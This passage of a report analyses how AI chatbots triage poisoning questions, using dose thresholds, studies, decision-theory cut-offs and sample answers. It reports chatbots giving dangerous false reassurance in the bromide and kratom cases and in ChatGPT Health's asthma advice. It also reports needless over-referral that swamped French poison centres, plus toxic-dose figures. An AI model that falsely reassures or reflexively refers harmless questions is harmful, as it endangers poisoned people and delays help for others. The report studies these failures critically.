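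Repeated small overdoses can add up over several days without any single dose looking alarming. Suppose a parent and a grandmother between them give the 12-kilogram child 7 millilitres of the US syrup six times a day for a fever. Each dose is about 19 milligrams per kilogram, but the daily total is 112 milligrams per kilogram. Under the UK rule, the child should go to hospital on the first day. Under the 2025 US and Canadian guideline, he exceeds the limit only after 48 hours, when it falls to 100 milligrams per kilogram a day. Chiew and colleagues would not send him to hospital at that point unless he had stomach pain, nausea or vomiting, but the Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne assesses any child who has had repeated doses totalling more than 100 milligrams per kilogram a day.

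This disagreement matters because repeated dosing is the more dangerous pattern in small children. Dart and colleagues found that nearly all paracetamol deaths reported in the medical literature among children under six followed repeated overdosing. A parent in this situation may not think of it as poisoning and may only ask the chatbot when the next dose is due. The chatbot should ask what the child has had over the past three days, who gave it, and whether any other medicine in the house also contains paracetamol.

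Chiew and colleagues describe a 665-milligram extended-release tablet that releases 31% of its paracetamol at once and the rest slowly. Some patients who overdosed on such tablets developed liver injury despite prompt standard treatment, so the 2019 guideline made their hospital treatment much more aggressive. Children's Health Queensland considers any amount above a normal daily dose, which it puts at 60 milligrams per kilogram, potentially toxic. Two of these tablets would give the 12-kilogram child 111 milligrams per kilogram, well under 200 but nearly twice the Queensland limit. The 2006 US guideline advises poison centres to treat extended-release paracetamol like the plain kind, but bases this on the weakest grade of evidence.

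If someone has taken other substances with paracetamol, the assistant has to judge each one separately, as specialists do with the other ingredients of a cold remedy. If two products both contain paracetamol, it has to add their paracetamol doses together. Opioids slow stomach emptying, so BMJ Best Practice suggests that hospitals consider a second blood test at six hours if the four-hour result is below the treatment line.

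Fasting for more than a day, eating disorders, cystic fibrosis, HIV and heavy drinking can reduce the liver's glutathione. BMJ Best Practice also lists people who have stopped eating because of toothache, who have a reason to take too many painkillers. Some medicines, including the epilepsy drugs carbamazepine and phenytoin and the herbal remedy St John's wort, raise the risk by making liver enzymes more active.

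Guidelines differ on how to manage these patients. Children's Health Queensland keeps its usual thresholds because it considers them already cautious. The Ministry of Defence suggests treating these patients whatever the dose, but its medics can't measure paracetamol in the blood. For repeated dosing, Dart and colleagues lower the limit to 100 milligrams per kilogram or 4 grams a day, whichever is less. Given this disagreement, a chatbot that learns of such a condition should direct the person to a poison centre even if the dose is below the usual threshold.

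Chiew and colleagues offer their thresholds as a guide for people without symptoms and recommend blood tests for anyone with symptoms. This advice is hard to apply to a feverish child who is vomiting, because early liver injury can look like a stomach bug, which is far more common. A blood test can distinguish the two, which nobody can do over chat.

An uncertain time of ingestion is a reason for hospital referral in both the UK and the US. When the time is known, the right time to arrive also depends on the product and the country. Liquid paracetamol peaks in the blood within about 30 minutes, while ordinary tablets take one to two hours. Australian hospitals therefore test well children under six two hours after ingestion if they have swallowed only liquid paracetamol. The US guideline sets four hours, with no such exception.

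### When dose is the wrong question

For some exposures the calculation is useless or even misleading. Milligrams per kilogram don't apply to a button battery, which injures the esophagus by passing a current through its moist lining and producing a caustic alkali there. A child who may have swallowed one needs an X-ray immediately, even if he is playing happily. If a parent says "the remote is open and I can't find the battery", the assistant already has enough information to refer the child.

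Sulfonylureas, diabetes tablets that make the pancreas release insulin, can be dangerous at doses that look small. One common 5-milligram glipizide tablet can push a small child's blood sugar dangerously low, sometimes many hours later. For a 12-kilogram child, that tablet is a dose of about 0.4 milligrams per kilogram, compared with a paracetamol threshold of 200. BMJ Best Practice lists sulfonylureas alongside methadone, colchicine and methanol, and recommends monitoring high-risk ingestions in hospital. It also recommends hospital after any exposure to cyanide. Corrosive products such as drain cleaner also can't be judged by dose per kilogram alone, because the harm depends on their concentration and what they touch.

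An assistant should identify the product before calculating a dose. If one missing tablet is enough to send a child to hospital, asking for the child's weight only delays that advice, and showing the calculation makes a small number look reassuring.

### Reading and arithmetic errors

Most dose errors come from putting the wrong number into the formula. In the worked example, 90 millilitres of the US syrup in a 12-kilogram child should come to 240 milligrams per kilogram. A single misreading can change the advice:

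| Misreading | Result | Effect under the US threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 pounds taken as 26 kilograms | 111 mg/kg | Child wrongly stays at home |
| 6 tablespoons (90 mL) taken as 6 teaspoons (30 mL) | 80 mg/kg | Child wrongly stays at home |
| 32 mg/mL syrup taken as 24 mg/mL | 180 mg/kg | Child wrongly stays at home |
| "160 mg per 5 mL" taken as 160 mg per mL | 1,200 mg/kg | Right disposition, needless terror |

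The last mistake would also change the disposition if the child had drunk only 20 millilitres. The true dose would be 53 milligrams per kilogram, but the misreading would give 267.

The strength of liquid paracetamol is easy to mistake because the bottles look similar. Children's Health Queensland counts at least four concentrations in Australia. Therapeutic Guidelines' *How much paracetamol constitutes a toxic dose?* lists three of them, at 24, 48 and 100 milligrams per millilitre. A 12-kilogram child reaches 200 milligrams per kilogram with 100 millilitres of the weakest, 50 of the middle one and 24 of the strongest. An assistant that assumes a default strength for "children's paracetamol" can misjudge the dose by a factor of four, so it should ask the parent to read out the label or photograph it.

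Some labels give the weight of a whole chemical salt, while the threshold is based only on the active part, and the usual example is iron. A ferrous sulfate tablet labelled 325 milligrams contains about 65 milligrams of iron. For the 12-kilogram child, five tablets come to 135 milligrams per kilogram of the salt but only 27 of iron. Iron thresholds are based on the iron alone, so a chatbot that compares the salt dose with them will raise a false alarm. If the label already gives the iron content and the chatbot reduces it again, it will underestimate the dose.

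The dose per kilogram also depends on the choice of body weight. For obese children, Children's Health Queensland uses ideal body weight, while Griffiths and colleagues use actual weight up to 110 kilograms. If an eight-year-old who weighs 45 kilograms, with an ideal weight of 26, mistakenly takes 5,500 milligrams, the dose is 122 milligrams per kilogram by actual weight and 212 by ideal weight. That dose exceeds the Queensland threshold only by ideal weight, but it exceeds the UK threshold of 75 by either weight.

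A model that looks up the threshold can also take the wrong number from the correct page. In the Sussex guideline, the threshold for a small child is 150 milligrams per kilogram, and 200 is the antidote dose for the second infusion. A chatbot that confused the two would advise keeping a British toddler at home after a dose of 160 milligrams per kilogram. The Ministry of Defence page also lists a threshold of 60 milligrams per kilogram, but only for paracetamol given into a vein. It is safer for a developer to store the thresholds in a checked table, by country, age and type of product, than to have the model look them up for every parent.

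### How well language models calculate doses

The most direct test of such arithmetic is encouraging but very small. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025) tested 101 nurses and three language models on nine paediatric dose calculations in the summer of 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 scored 100, the nurses averaged 93, and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 66. With only nine questions, a model that answers all of them correctly could still have a true error rate of more than a quarter. Calculating a dose to give a patient is also easier than working out from a half-empty bottle how much a toddler drank.

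Models scored lower when they had to judge whether a case contained an error. For *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025), pharmacists and paediatric specialists wrote 60 cases of children on medication, half of which contained one error. Twelve errors were wrong doses, eight were wrong frequencies and ten were wrong drugs. In English, GPT-5 judged 82% of the cases correctly and GPT-4o 77%, so the researchers cautioned against generalising from GPT-4o's perfect score on the nine calculations.

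GPT-5 caught 27 of the 30 errors but also reported errors in 8 of the 30 cases that had none, so it raised false alarms more often than it missed errors. Its accuracy fell to 75% when the researchers put the same cases in Arabic. When they repeated the test two weeks later, GPT-5 gave the same English answer in about 87% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 70%. Most of the errors weren't about dose, so these figures reflect knowledge of drugs as well as arithmetic and can't show how often a model divides wrongly. The cases also contained complete and accurate information, which frightened parents usually don't provide.

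Newer models have replaced all of these and are much better at mathematics, so division is unlikely to be the main problem now. Working out the right volume, strength and weight from "he's about 26 and there's maybe a third left" is harder, and neither study measured how well models do it.

A developer can have a short program do the arithmetic instead of the model. The model collects the smallest and largest possible volume, the strength, the weight, the age and the country, and the program returns both ends of the dose range and the threshold. The program can also catch some bad inputs. If a two-year-old's weight is entered as 26 kilograms, the parent probably meant 26 pounds, and a strength of 160 milligrams per millilitre for a children's syrup is almost certainly a misread label. In either case, the assistant should check with the parent before it says anything about staying at home.

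## Weighing a missed poisoning against a needless alarm

An assistant that has worked out a dose range still has to decide how much risk justifies a trip to hospital. That depends on how the harm of a missed poisoning compares with the harm of a needless alarm, and recent reports link chatbots to both.

### When a chatbot is too reassuring

A 60-year-old man in Washington state wanted to cut table salt (sodium chloride) out of his diet. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*, he consulted ChatGPT and then ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. Bromide leaves the body so slowly that daily doses build up, and he developed paranoia and hallucinations. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Salt Substitute Advice Leads to Bromide Poisoning Hospitalization* reports that he recovered enough to go home after three weeks of saline,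 electrolytes and antipsychotic drugs.

His doctors published the case in 2025 but never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, an old model even then, a similar question, and it listed sodium bromide as an alternative without a toxicity warning. They thought the answer he read was probably about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. Drummond writes that the patient "was told" the swap was a good choice, but no one has established that.

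The chatbot gave the man bad advice before any exposure, so this was not a triage error. A more cautious rule for sending people to hospital would not have protected him, because he was not asking about a poisoning. The chatbot might have helped by asking why he wanted to replace chloride, or by saying that bromide is unsafe to eat.

In the second case, Drummond writes, a 19-year-old in California died after combining kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, with the sedative Xanax. By her account, ChatGPT had assured him that the combination would "smooth out" his high and ease his nausea, but the drugs slowed his breathing. The chatbot's reply was dangerous whatever he did next, because both substances can depress breathing. It is harder to show that the reply caused his death, since he might have taken the drugs anyway.

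Whether this was also a triage error depends on when he asked. If he had taken neither drug, the chatbot gave bad advice about a future exposure, as in the bromide case. If he had already taken kratom and felt sick, he was reporting a symptom after an exposure, and the chatbot should have assessed that symptom before discussing a second drug. People who ask how to feel better after taking a drug may not think they are asking about poisoning, so an assistant that checks for poisoning only when a message includes the word "poison" or "overdose" will miss them.

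These two cases can't be used to estimate how often chatbots give dangerous reassurance, because journalists and doctors write about people who were harmed, not those who got the same answer and ignored it.

### What a delay costs

False reassurance after an exposure does harm mainly by delaying treatment. The clearest figures are for paracetamol. *Efficacy of Oral N-Acetylcysteine in the Treatment of Acetaminophen Overdose* (Smilkstein et al., 1988) analysed 2,540 patients who received the antidote in the US. Among those whose blood levels put them at probable risk, serious liver injury developed in 6.1% of those treated within 10 hours and 26.4% of those treated between 10 and 24 hours.

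That is about 20 more liver injuries per 100 patients at risk. Treatment timing was not randomized, so the early and late groups may have differed in other ways, but the way the antidote works makes a large effect of delay plausible. Most patients with this kind of injury recover, but a few need a transplant or die.

Someone who asks a chatbot for help two hours after an overdose is well within the eight-hour window for the antidote, so spending 20 minutes on the phone to a poison centre would do them almost no medical harm. If the chatbot tells them to go to bed and see how they feel in the morning, they may miss the whole period in which the antidote works best.

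### The French call surge

French poison centres have had the opposite problem. On 23 July 2026, Google launched AI Overviews in France, which puts AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris poison centre, says calls there have since risen by as much as 100% or more, according to an Agence France-Presse story published by Noovo Info, *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026). Korvaul (2026) gives further figures in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*.

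| Centre | Rise in July and August | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | 51% | 42% to 51% (Korvaul) |
| Lyon | 33% | |
| Toulouse | 22% | 250 to 300 calls a day, against about 100 normally (Korvaul) |
| Marseille | 78% | "Recently" 140% (Noovo Info) |
| Paris | | Up to 100% or more since 23 July (Noovo Info) |

The Toulouse figures look inconsistent, since 250 calls a day would be a rise of 150%, not 22%. Calls may have kept rising after August, as they did in Marseille, or the two sources may have counted different things.

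Langrand says that callers mention consulting Google or ChatGPT in at least half of calls. Some apologise for ringing about something that seemed minor to them, explaining that the AI frightened them and gave them the number. Staff have been asked about a yoghurt one day past its date, a salad that had a slug in it and a crêpe left out of the fridge. *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* (Antipov, 2026) describes a junior doctor in Marseille who demonstrated the problem for television. She told an AI tool that she had found an insect in a cabbage, removed it, then washed, cooked and eaten the cabbage.

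The Marseille centre now receives 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 in the evening. If the average call takes six minutes, that is enough to keep four people busy without a break. Katharina von Fabeck, who runs the centre, told Agence France-Presse that one person covers the night and that the phone rings constantly. In Paris, two doctors have already given up their shifts, even though pharmacy and medical students are helping.

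The Marseille centre has only one line, which hospital doctors also use. An intensive-care doctor whose comatose patient urgently needs an antidote may now have to wait behind someone calling about a yoghurt. Von Fabeck warns that the wait could have serious consequences, but the press reports describe no patient harmed by such a delay.

On 14 October the French association of poison centres asked the health ministry for another 2 million euros a year. The ministry told Agence France-Presse it was studying solutions. French toxicologists have also written to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude asking for better answers. They had received no reply by 26 November.

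### Did AI cause the surge?

The timing suggests that Google, rather than ChatGPT, caused the surge, because Langrand describes a sudden rise from a specific date and ChatGPT had been available in France for years. The surge also continued after the summer holidays, which might have explained a brief rise in July and August. In Marseille, the increase grew from 78% to 140% by late November.

Callers' accounts are also consistent with AI prompting the extra calls. If calls doubled and AI prompted every extra one, half of all callers would now mention AI, which is roughly what the Paris staff hear. But Google now shows its summary to many people who would have called anyway, and their truthful reports of consulting an AI first could produce the same share. The apologetic callers are better evidence because they say why they rang. To measure the effect, staff could ask a random sample of callers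 whether they already planned to ring before reading the AI's answer.

Other causes probably contributed. The launch was national, but calls rose more than three times as much in Marseille as in Toulouse during the same two months. AI tools may give some centres' numbers more often than others, or local events may have played a part. Callers who can't get through hang up and redial, so congestion can raise the call count if a centre counts attempts. It is unclear from the published percentages whether the centres compared these months with the previous summer or with the weeks before the launch, which matters because their work changes with the season.

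France got AI Overviews late, so other countries offer a comparison. PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* reports that Google had extended the feature to nine other European countries sixteen months earlier, in March 2025. Belgium was one of them. The Belgian poison centre, Centre Antipoisons, recorded only 1.33% more exposure calls in 2025 than in 2024, or about two more a day. By Antipov's figures, Marseille now takes about 100 more calls a day than it did before July.

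Belgium is a weak comparison, however, because most Belgians speak Dutch or French and AI Overviews launched there only in English (Budaraju, 2025, *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe*). Google launched the feature in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish at the same time, so poison-centre records from Germany or Italy would be a much better test.

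The Belgian records also offer slight evidence that AI could reduce some calls. Requests for information, which would include asking whether an old yoghurt is safe to eat, have gradually fallen. The centre credits its press work, social media and new website, but the website launched only on 1 December 2025, too late to explain much of the year's decline. Some people may instead be getting a satisfactory answer from a chatbot, and they don't appear in the centre's records because they don't ring. Von Fabeck's Belgian colleagues have since changed their website to deal with AI-prompted calls, and she says it is too early to know whether that has worked.

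AI answers probably caused most of the French surge, and Google's launch is the best explanation for when it started. The size of the effect is uncertain. The surge doesn't prove that the AI tools were too cautious overall, because that depends on how many of the extra callers had a real poisoning they would otherwise have ignored. French centres log every call, so they could work this out.

### Where to set the cut-off

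The *cut-off* is the estimated probability of serious harm at which an assistant moves to more urgent advice. In *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975), the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to derive a cut-off for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to sending someone to hospital.

Let *p* be the probability that a person will come to serious harm without hospital care. Let *A* be the cost of a needless alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, both measured against having given the right advice. If the assistant sends everyone with this probability to hospital, the average cost per person is (1 − *p*) × *A*, because a share 1 − *p* of them did not need to go. If it keeps them all at home, the average cost is *p* × *M*. Hospital is the better choice when

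*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

and solving for *p* gives the cut-off:

*p\** = *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless alarm, the cut-off for sending a child to hospital is a 1 in 51 chance of serious harm, or about 2%. Among 51 children who each have that chance, sending them all to hospital causes 50 needless trips on average. Keeping them all at home causes one miss on average, which is equally bad.

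| Cost of a needless alarm : cost of a miss | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 9.1% |
| 1 : 50 | 2.0% |
| 1 : 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |

These ratios are illustrative, and the real costs are only partly known. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality put the average cost of an emergency visit that ended in discharge at $750 in 2021. That excludes lost work, childcare and distress, so $1,000 is a reasonable round figure for a needless trip. At a ratio of 1 to 50, a missed poisoning would then cost $50,000.

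US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. At that value, $50,000 per miss corresponds to one death in every 260 misses, not counting survivors' injuries. If one miss in 26 were fatal, the ratio would be 1 to 500 and the cut-off would fall to 0.2%. The cost of a miss therefore varies greatly with the poison. A developer who uses the same cut-off for a button battery and a skin cream will miss too many battery emergencies or raise too many needless alarms about skin cream.

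The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the ratio implied by experts' decisions. If experts send a child to hospital for a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious harm, they are treating a miss as at least 999 times as bad as a needless trip. They may well endorse that ratio for a child's death, but perhaps not for an injury that heals. Asking experts what they would do in a series of cases with stated risks is an easier way to find their ratio than asking them directly how many times worse damage to a child's liver is than a needless trip.

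The two errors also have consequences for different people. Korvaul attributes the cautious answers to developers' wish to avoid legal liability. No company has confirmed this, but the incentive exists, because a company may be sued over a missed poisoning but pays nothing when a family spends the night in a waiting room. If a developer counts only 1% of the true harm of a needless alarm, a ratio of 1 to 50 becomes 1 to 5,000, and the cut-off drops from 2% to 0.02%. If it ignores needless alarms altogether, the cut-off is zero and the assistant refers everybody.

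The formula uses the probability of harm, not the chance of crossing a referral threshold. The 12-kilogram American child who drank between 40 and 76 millilitres of paracetamol syrup had about a 3% chance of exceeding the threshold. Even if one in 20 children just above it would come to serious harm without treatment, his risk of serious harm would be 0.15%. At a ratio of 1 to 50, that is far too low to justify sending him straight to hospital, though it may justify a phone call.

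### Adding the poison centre as a third option

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing before deciding whether to treat. Here, the test is a call to a poison centre. The call imposes a burden *c*, which includes the caller's time, the specialist's time and any delay to other callers. We assume for now that the centre always decides correctly, so *c* is the only burden of calling.

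Calling is better than staying at home when *c* is less than *p* × *M*, that is, when

*p* > *c* ÷ *M*

and better than going straight to hospital when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *A*, that is, when

*p* < 1 − *c* ÷ *A*

The assistant should advise calling the poison centre when the risk falls between these two limits. If a needless alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed poisoning as 50 and a quick call as 0.05, the limits are 0.1% and 95%. The child's risk of 0.15% is just inside that range, so his parents should call.

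The range is so wide because a short call can spare someone a needless hospital trip or catch a dangerous poisoning. This range explains why "call the poison centre" is usually the safe default, but below its lower limit a call isn't worthwhile. If the chance of serious harm from a pasteurised yoghurt one day past its date is one in a million, staying at home has an average loss of 0.00005, a thousandth of the loss from even a quick call, so a chatbot is wrong to refer this question to a poison centre even when the line is free.

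In practice, centres also make mistakes, mostly by being too cautious. If the centre sends one in 20 harmless callers to hospital, that adds 0.05 to the average burden of a harmless call, and the lower limit doubles to about 0.2%. Misses by the centre matter less to this calculation as long as they are rare. If the centre missed one serious case in 100, a seriously poisoned person would still be far better off calling than staying at home.

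Most economic studies of poison centres have measured the value of the hospital visits they prevent. In a 2012 report for the US poison centres' association, the consultancy Lewin Group estimated that the centres saved $13.39 for every dollar spent on them. According to figures in the Australian survey by Huynh and colleagues, 100 calls prevented roughly 17 hospital visits. These savings do not carry over to the French surge, since someone who rings about a slug in a salad on an AI's suggestion would probably not have gone to hospital otherwise.

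The French funding request gives a rough idea of what the staff time costs. If each of the eight centres takes an average of 50 to 100 extra calls a day, together they will take 146,000 to 292,000 extra calls a year. Two million euros would then work out at 7 to 14 euros per call. Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of an emergency visit, so answering extra calls is affordable as long as somebody has paid for the staff. The bigger problem is that callers have to wait when the extra staff aren't funded.

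### When the line is busy

As a phone line becomes congested, the penalty assigned to each call rises and the range in which calling is best narrows from both ends. The table keeps the penalty at 1 for a needless alarm and 50 for a missed poisoning.

| Cost of a call | Stay at home if risk is below | Call the poison centre if risk is | Go to hospital if risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.1% to 95% | 95% |
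| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.4% to 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% to 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.8% to 10% | 10% |
| 0.98 or more | 2% | never | 2% |

In the last row, calling the poison centre is so burdensome that it is no longer a useful option, so the assistant returns to the two-option cut-off. People with a low risk stay at home without expert advice, and some of them are poisoned. People with a moderate risk go straight to hospital, though most of them don't need to.

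Waiting times can rise abruptly as calls increase. A lone night specialist who spends six minutes on the average call can handle ten an hour. If five people an hour ring at random times, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of six minutes. If nine people an hour ring, an 80% rise similar to Marseille's in July and August, the average wait is 54 minutes. This assumes that the load continues long enough for the queue to settle and that nobody hangs up, so a real night would probably be less extreme. Most of the waiting added by an extra call falls on other callers. Their combined waiting time grows by about 12 minutes when the specialist is getting five calls an hour, and by about nine hours when the specialist is getting nine.

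The table assumes that waiting harms everyone equally, but a delay harms a poisoned caller more than a well one. If *d* is this extra harm, calling is better than staying at home when *p* is above *c* ÷ (*M* − *d*), and better than going to hospital when *p* is below (*A* − *c*) ÷ (*A* + *d*). When *c* is 0.2 and *d* is 5, a tenth of *M*, the lower limit rises only from 0.4% to 0.44%, but the upper limit falls from 80% to 13%. For a person with a 30% risk, it is therefore better to ring first if there is no wait, and to go directly to hospital if there is.

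The harm from a delay depends on what was swallowed. Half an hour on hold makes little difference two hours after a paracetamol overdose, but it can worsen the burn when a child has swallowed a button battery. For a swallowed battery, the assistant should therefore advise going straight to hospital, without calling first.

The advice of an assistant used by millions of people affects how long callers wait to reach a poison centre. For one worried parent, calling is almost always sensible. But if an assistant tells everyone with a mouldy piece of bread to call, all callers wait longer, including the parent whose child has swallowed tablets. A developer therefore can't treat the burden of a call as fixed. It would help if poison centres published current waiting times in a form that assistants could read.

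The French centres are considering a recorded message that asks callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. It would shorten the queue, but feeling well soon after an exposure is poor evidence of safety. Someone who took too much paracetamol at nine in the evening and feels well at eleven would be told to ring back in the morning, when the antidote works less well. The message could instead ask callers with questions about spoiled food to wait and put through everyone with a question about medicines. This would remove many of the needless calls with much less danger. A separate line for hospital doctors would also protect the sickest patients, regardless of what the public calls about.

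### How cautious should an assistant be?

The argument for strong caution starts from how little a chatbot knows about an exposure. The California Poison Control System warns in Lassen News that many exposures are harmless but others are urgent, and that people can't always tell which. Craig Smollin, one of its medical directors, says that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure". An assistant that doesn't know the dose or the product can't make up for that with general knowledge, even if Smollin's job at a poison centre biases him and even though models have improved quickly. If the assistant underestimates the risk, a cut-off for seeking help that seems sensible will keep poisoned people at home.

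Caution also does little harm if it leads only to a phone call. According to ACCATC's *Rapport annuel pancanadien 2022 des centres antipoison* (2026), the annual report of Canada's poison centres, in most cases the exposed person gets advice on managing at home and avoids a long wait in an overloaded health system. A missed poisoning can cause permanent harm, which is far worse than the inconvenience of a needless call. French toxicologists still seem to accept this. Antipov reports that they don't want to discourage people from calling, because they might miss a dangerous poisoning.

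The argument against caution is that it also leads to deaths if it delays an antidote for somebody else, and that people stop listening to warnings that are usually wrong. Nobody has measured this second effect for chatbots and poisoning, but it is well known in other fields. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

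Both are imperfect parallels. Doctors see drug alerts many times a day, while most parents ask about a poisoning once in a few years and have little chance to tire of the warnings. But people also ask the same chatbot about headaches, rashes and old leftovers. If it tells them to seek urgent help each time, they may have stopped believing it by the time a child swallows something dangerous.

A small loss of trust can cancel the benefit of extra caution. Suppose one assistant recognises 95% of serious poisonings and its users follow 90% of its urgent advice, so about 86% of seriously poisoned people get help. A more cautious assistant recognises 99% but raises many more false alarms. If those alarms lead users to follow only 80% of its urgent advice, about 79% of seriously poisoned people get help. The more cautious assistant gets help to more people only if users follow more than about 86%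 of its urgent advice.

An assistant has the most reason to be cautious when it lacks facts that could change the answer, such as which tablets a child found or how many are gone. A call to a poison centre is then worth making even at a risk of a few in 1,000, provided somebody answers promptly. There is little reason to call about a yoghurt, a slug or a washed cabbage, because the assistant already has enough information to say that the risk is negligible, and a specialist would learn nothing more by phone. Much of the French surge seems to consist of such questions. Reassuring those people would free the line without raising the level of risk at which the assistant recommends a call for anyone who might have been poisoned.

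## Asking, advising and handing over

A cut-off sets how much risk justifies a trip to hospital, but a frightened parent sees only the assistant's questions and answer. If a child has stopped breathing, the assistant should tell the person to call an ambulance before it asks or explains anything.

### The order of the conversation

The assistant should look for danger signs first. Rutgers Health lists trouble breathing, difficulty waking and seizures as reasons to call 911, the US emergency number. If the first message mentions one of these, the assistant should tell the user to call an ambulance, without asking any questions. Otherwise, it can check for all three by asking, "Is he awake, breathing normally and behaving like himself?"

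After that, a question is worth asking only if a plausible answer would change the disposition. If someone may have swallowed a button battery, the assistant doesn't need to ask about dose, but for paracetamol syrup it needs to ask several questions about it. Users rarely volunteer everything that matters. Researchers who read 30 conversations from a trial of chatbots as medical assistants found that participants had often given incomplete or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). If a parent doesn't know the answer, the assistant should decide without it.

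The answer should start with the disposition and how soon to act, because a parent holding a toddler may read only the first line. It should then give the reason, followed by first aid and then *safety-net advice*, which tells people which changes to watch for, how long to watch, and what to do if those changes appear.

A language model that begins its answer with the disposition, such as "stay at home", commits itself before working through the case. The developer can have the model reason out of the user's sight before it writes the answer, and should also check that the reasoning and the advice agree. Mount Sinai described an asthma scenario in which ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

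### First aid and common mistakes

Some first aid has to come before a phone call. Someone who has inhaled a poison should get to fresh air right away, according to *What Can You Do?*, a US government page. A splashed eye needs lukewarm running water for about 15 minutes, and so does splashed skin once the wet clothing is off. The Texas Poison Center Network's rule in *Poison help 24/7*, "Do not try to treat the person yourself", is sensible for swallowed poisons, but a parent who took it literally would not rinse drain cleaner out of a child's eye.

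The best-known mistake is making someone vomit with fingers, salt water or ipecac, a syrup parents once kept for this purpose. Drain cleaner burns the esophagus a second time when it comes back up. Lamp oil can get into the lungs, and a drowsy person can choke. Salt water can also poison a small child.

People also try to neutralise an acid with an alkali, which produces heat, or give food and drink to someone who is barely awake. Parents should give activated charcoal only if a poison centre or hospital recommends it. Honey is a rare exception to the rule against home remedies. US guidance recommends it for children over a year old who have recently swallowed a button battery, because it slows the burn, but nobody should delay leaving for hospital to look for some.

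The assistant should mention only the mistakes this user might make. For example, it doesn't need to warn a parent about lamp oil when their child has eaten a crayon.

### Three model answers

A two-year-old has bitten the tip off a children's crayon and swallowed it. Her father, who lives in the US, writes that she is breathing normally and has gone back to playing. A good answer is short:

> She can stay at home, and you don't need to call anyone. Children's crayons are mostly wax, and a bite of one won't poison her. Take away any loose pieces and give her some water. You may see the colour in her diaper. Call 911 if she starts choking or struggling to breathe.

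A poor answer sounds more careful:

> Crayons are usually non-toxic, but every child is different and I can't give medical advice. Please contact Poison Control or your nearest emergency department right away.

This is over-triage. The father has already supplied everything a specialist would need. The answer also leaves him to choose between a phone call and a night in a waiting room.

The next case is the 12-kilogram American child who drank 60 to 90 millilitres of paracetamol syrup at about 3 pm. The US referral threshold falls within that range, and his mother can't narrow down the amount. He seems well.

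> Call Poison Help now at 1-800-222-1222. He may have drunk enough acetaminophen to damage his liver, and he could look well for most of a day even if he needs treatment. Don't make him vomit, and don't give him any more acetaminophen. Have the bottle in your hand when you call. If you can't get through within 15 minutes, take him to the emergency department. He should be there by 7 pm for a blood test. Call 911 if he becomes hard to wake or has trouble breathing.

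The poor version contains several true statements:

> Children's acetaminophen is very safe when used correctly, and serious harm is rare. He probably drank less than a toxic amount. Keep an eye on him overnight and call a doctor if he vomits or seems unwell.

It gives false reassurance, because this child is as likely to be above the threshold as below it, and watching him overnight could delay the antidote too long.

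In the last case, a woman writes that her father took extra oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, for his back and that she can hardly wake him.

> Call 911 now and put the phone on speaker. The oxycodone may be slowing his breathing dangerously. If you have naloxone, give it to him. Lay him on his side and stay with him. If he stops breathing, tell the dispatcher and do what they say. Don't give him anything to eat or drink.

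Compare this:

> Oxycodone can cause drowsiness, especially in older adults. How many tablets did he take, and what strength are they? Does he have any other conditions? If he becomes unresponsive, seek emergency care.

This is under-triage. None of the questions could change the disposition, and the last sentence describes something already happening as a future possibility.

### When someone may have meant to harm themselves

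If someone has taken something to harm themselves, the assistant should send them to emergency care at once, whatever the substance or amount. If they are thinking about it but have taken nothing, they need human help immediately, through a crisis line (988 in the US) or an emergency department.

In both situations the assistant should not discuss dose thresholds, because a suicidal person could learn from them how much would be dangerous. A low reported dose is also poor evidence of safety, since people may hide what else they took. Even if the tablets were harmless, the person may try again the same night. The assistant should leave questions about the dose to hospital staff and ask whether the person is awake and breathing normally, whether anyone is with them, and whether that companion can stay and move any remaining medicines out of reach.

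Many people don't state their intent, so when a teenager or adult has taken more than an accident would explain, the assistant should ask plainly, "Did you take these to hurt yourself?" Research has found no evidence that asking this makes suicidal thoughts more likely. Unless the answer is a clear no, the assistant should assume self-harm. If the person later says "I was only joking," the assistant should not go back to discussing amounts.

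Existing alerts that direct people to a crisis line can fail to appear. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) presented ChatGPT Health with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, 32 times each. The alert appeared in only 41 of the 224 responses. It appeared most often, in 23 of 32 responses, for a patient with passive suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant had failed. It never appeared for two patients with active suicidal thoughts and an identified method.

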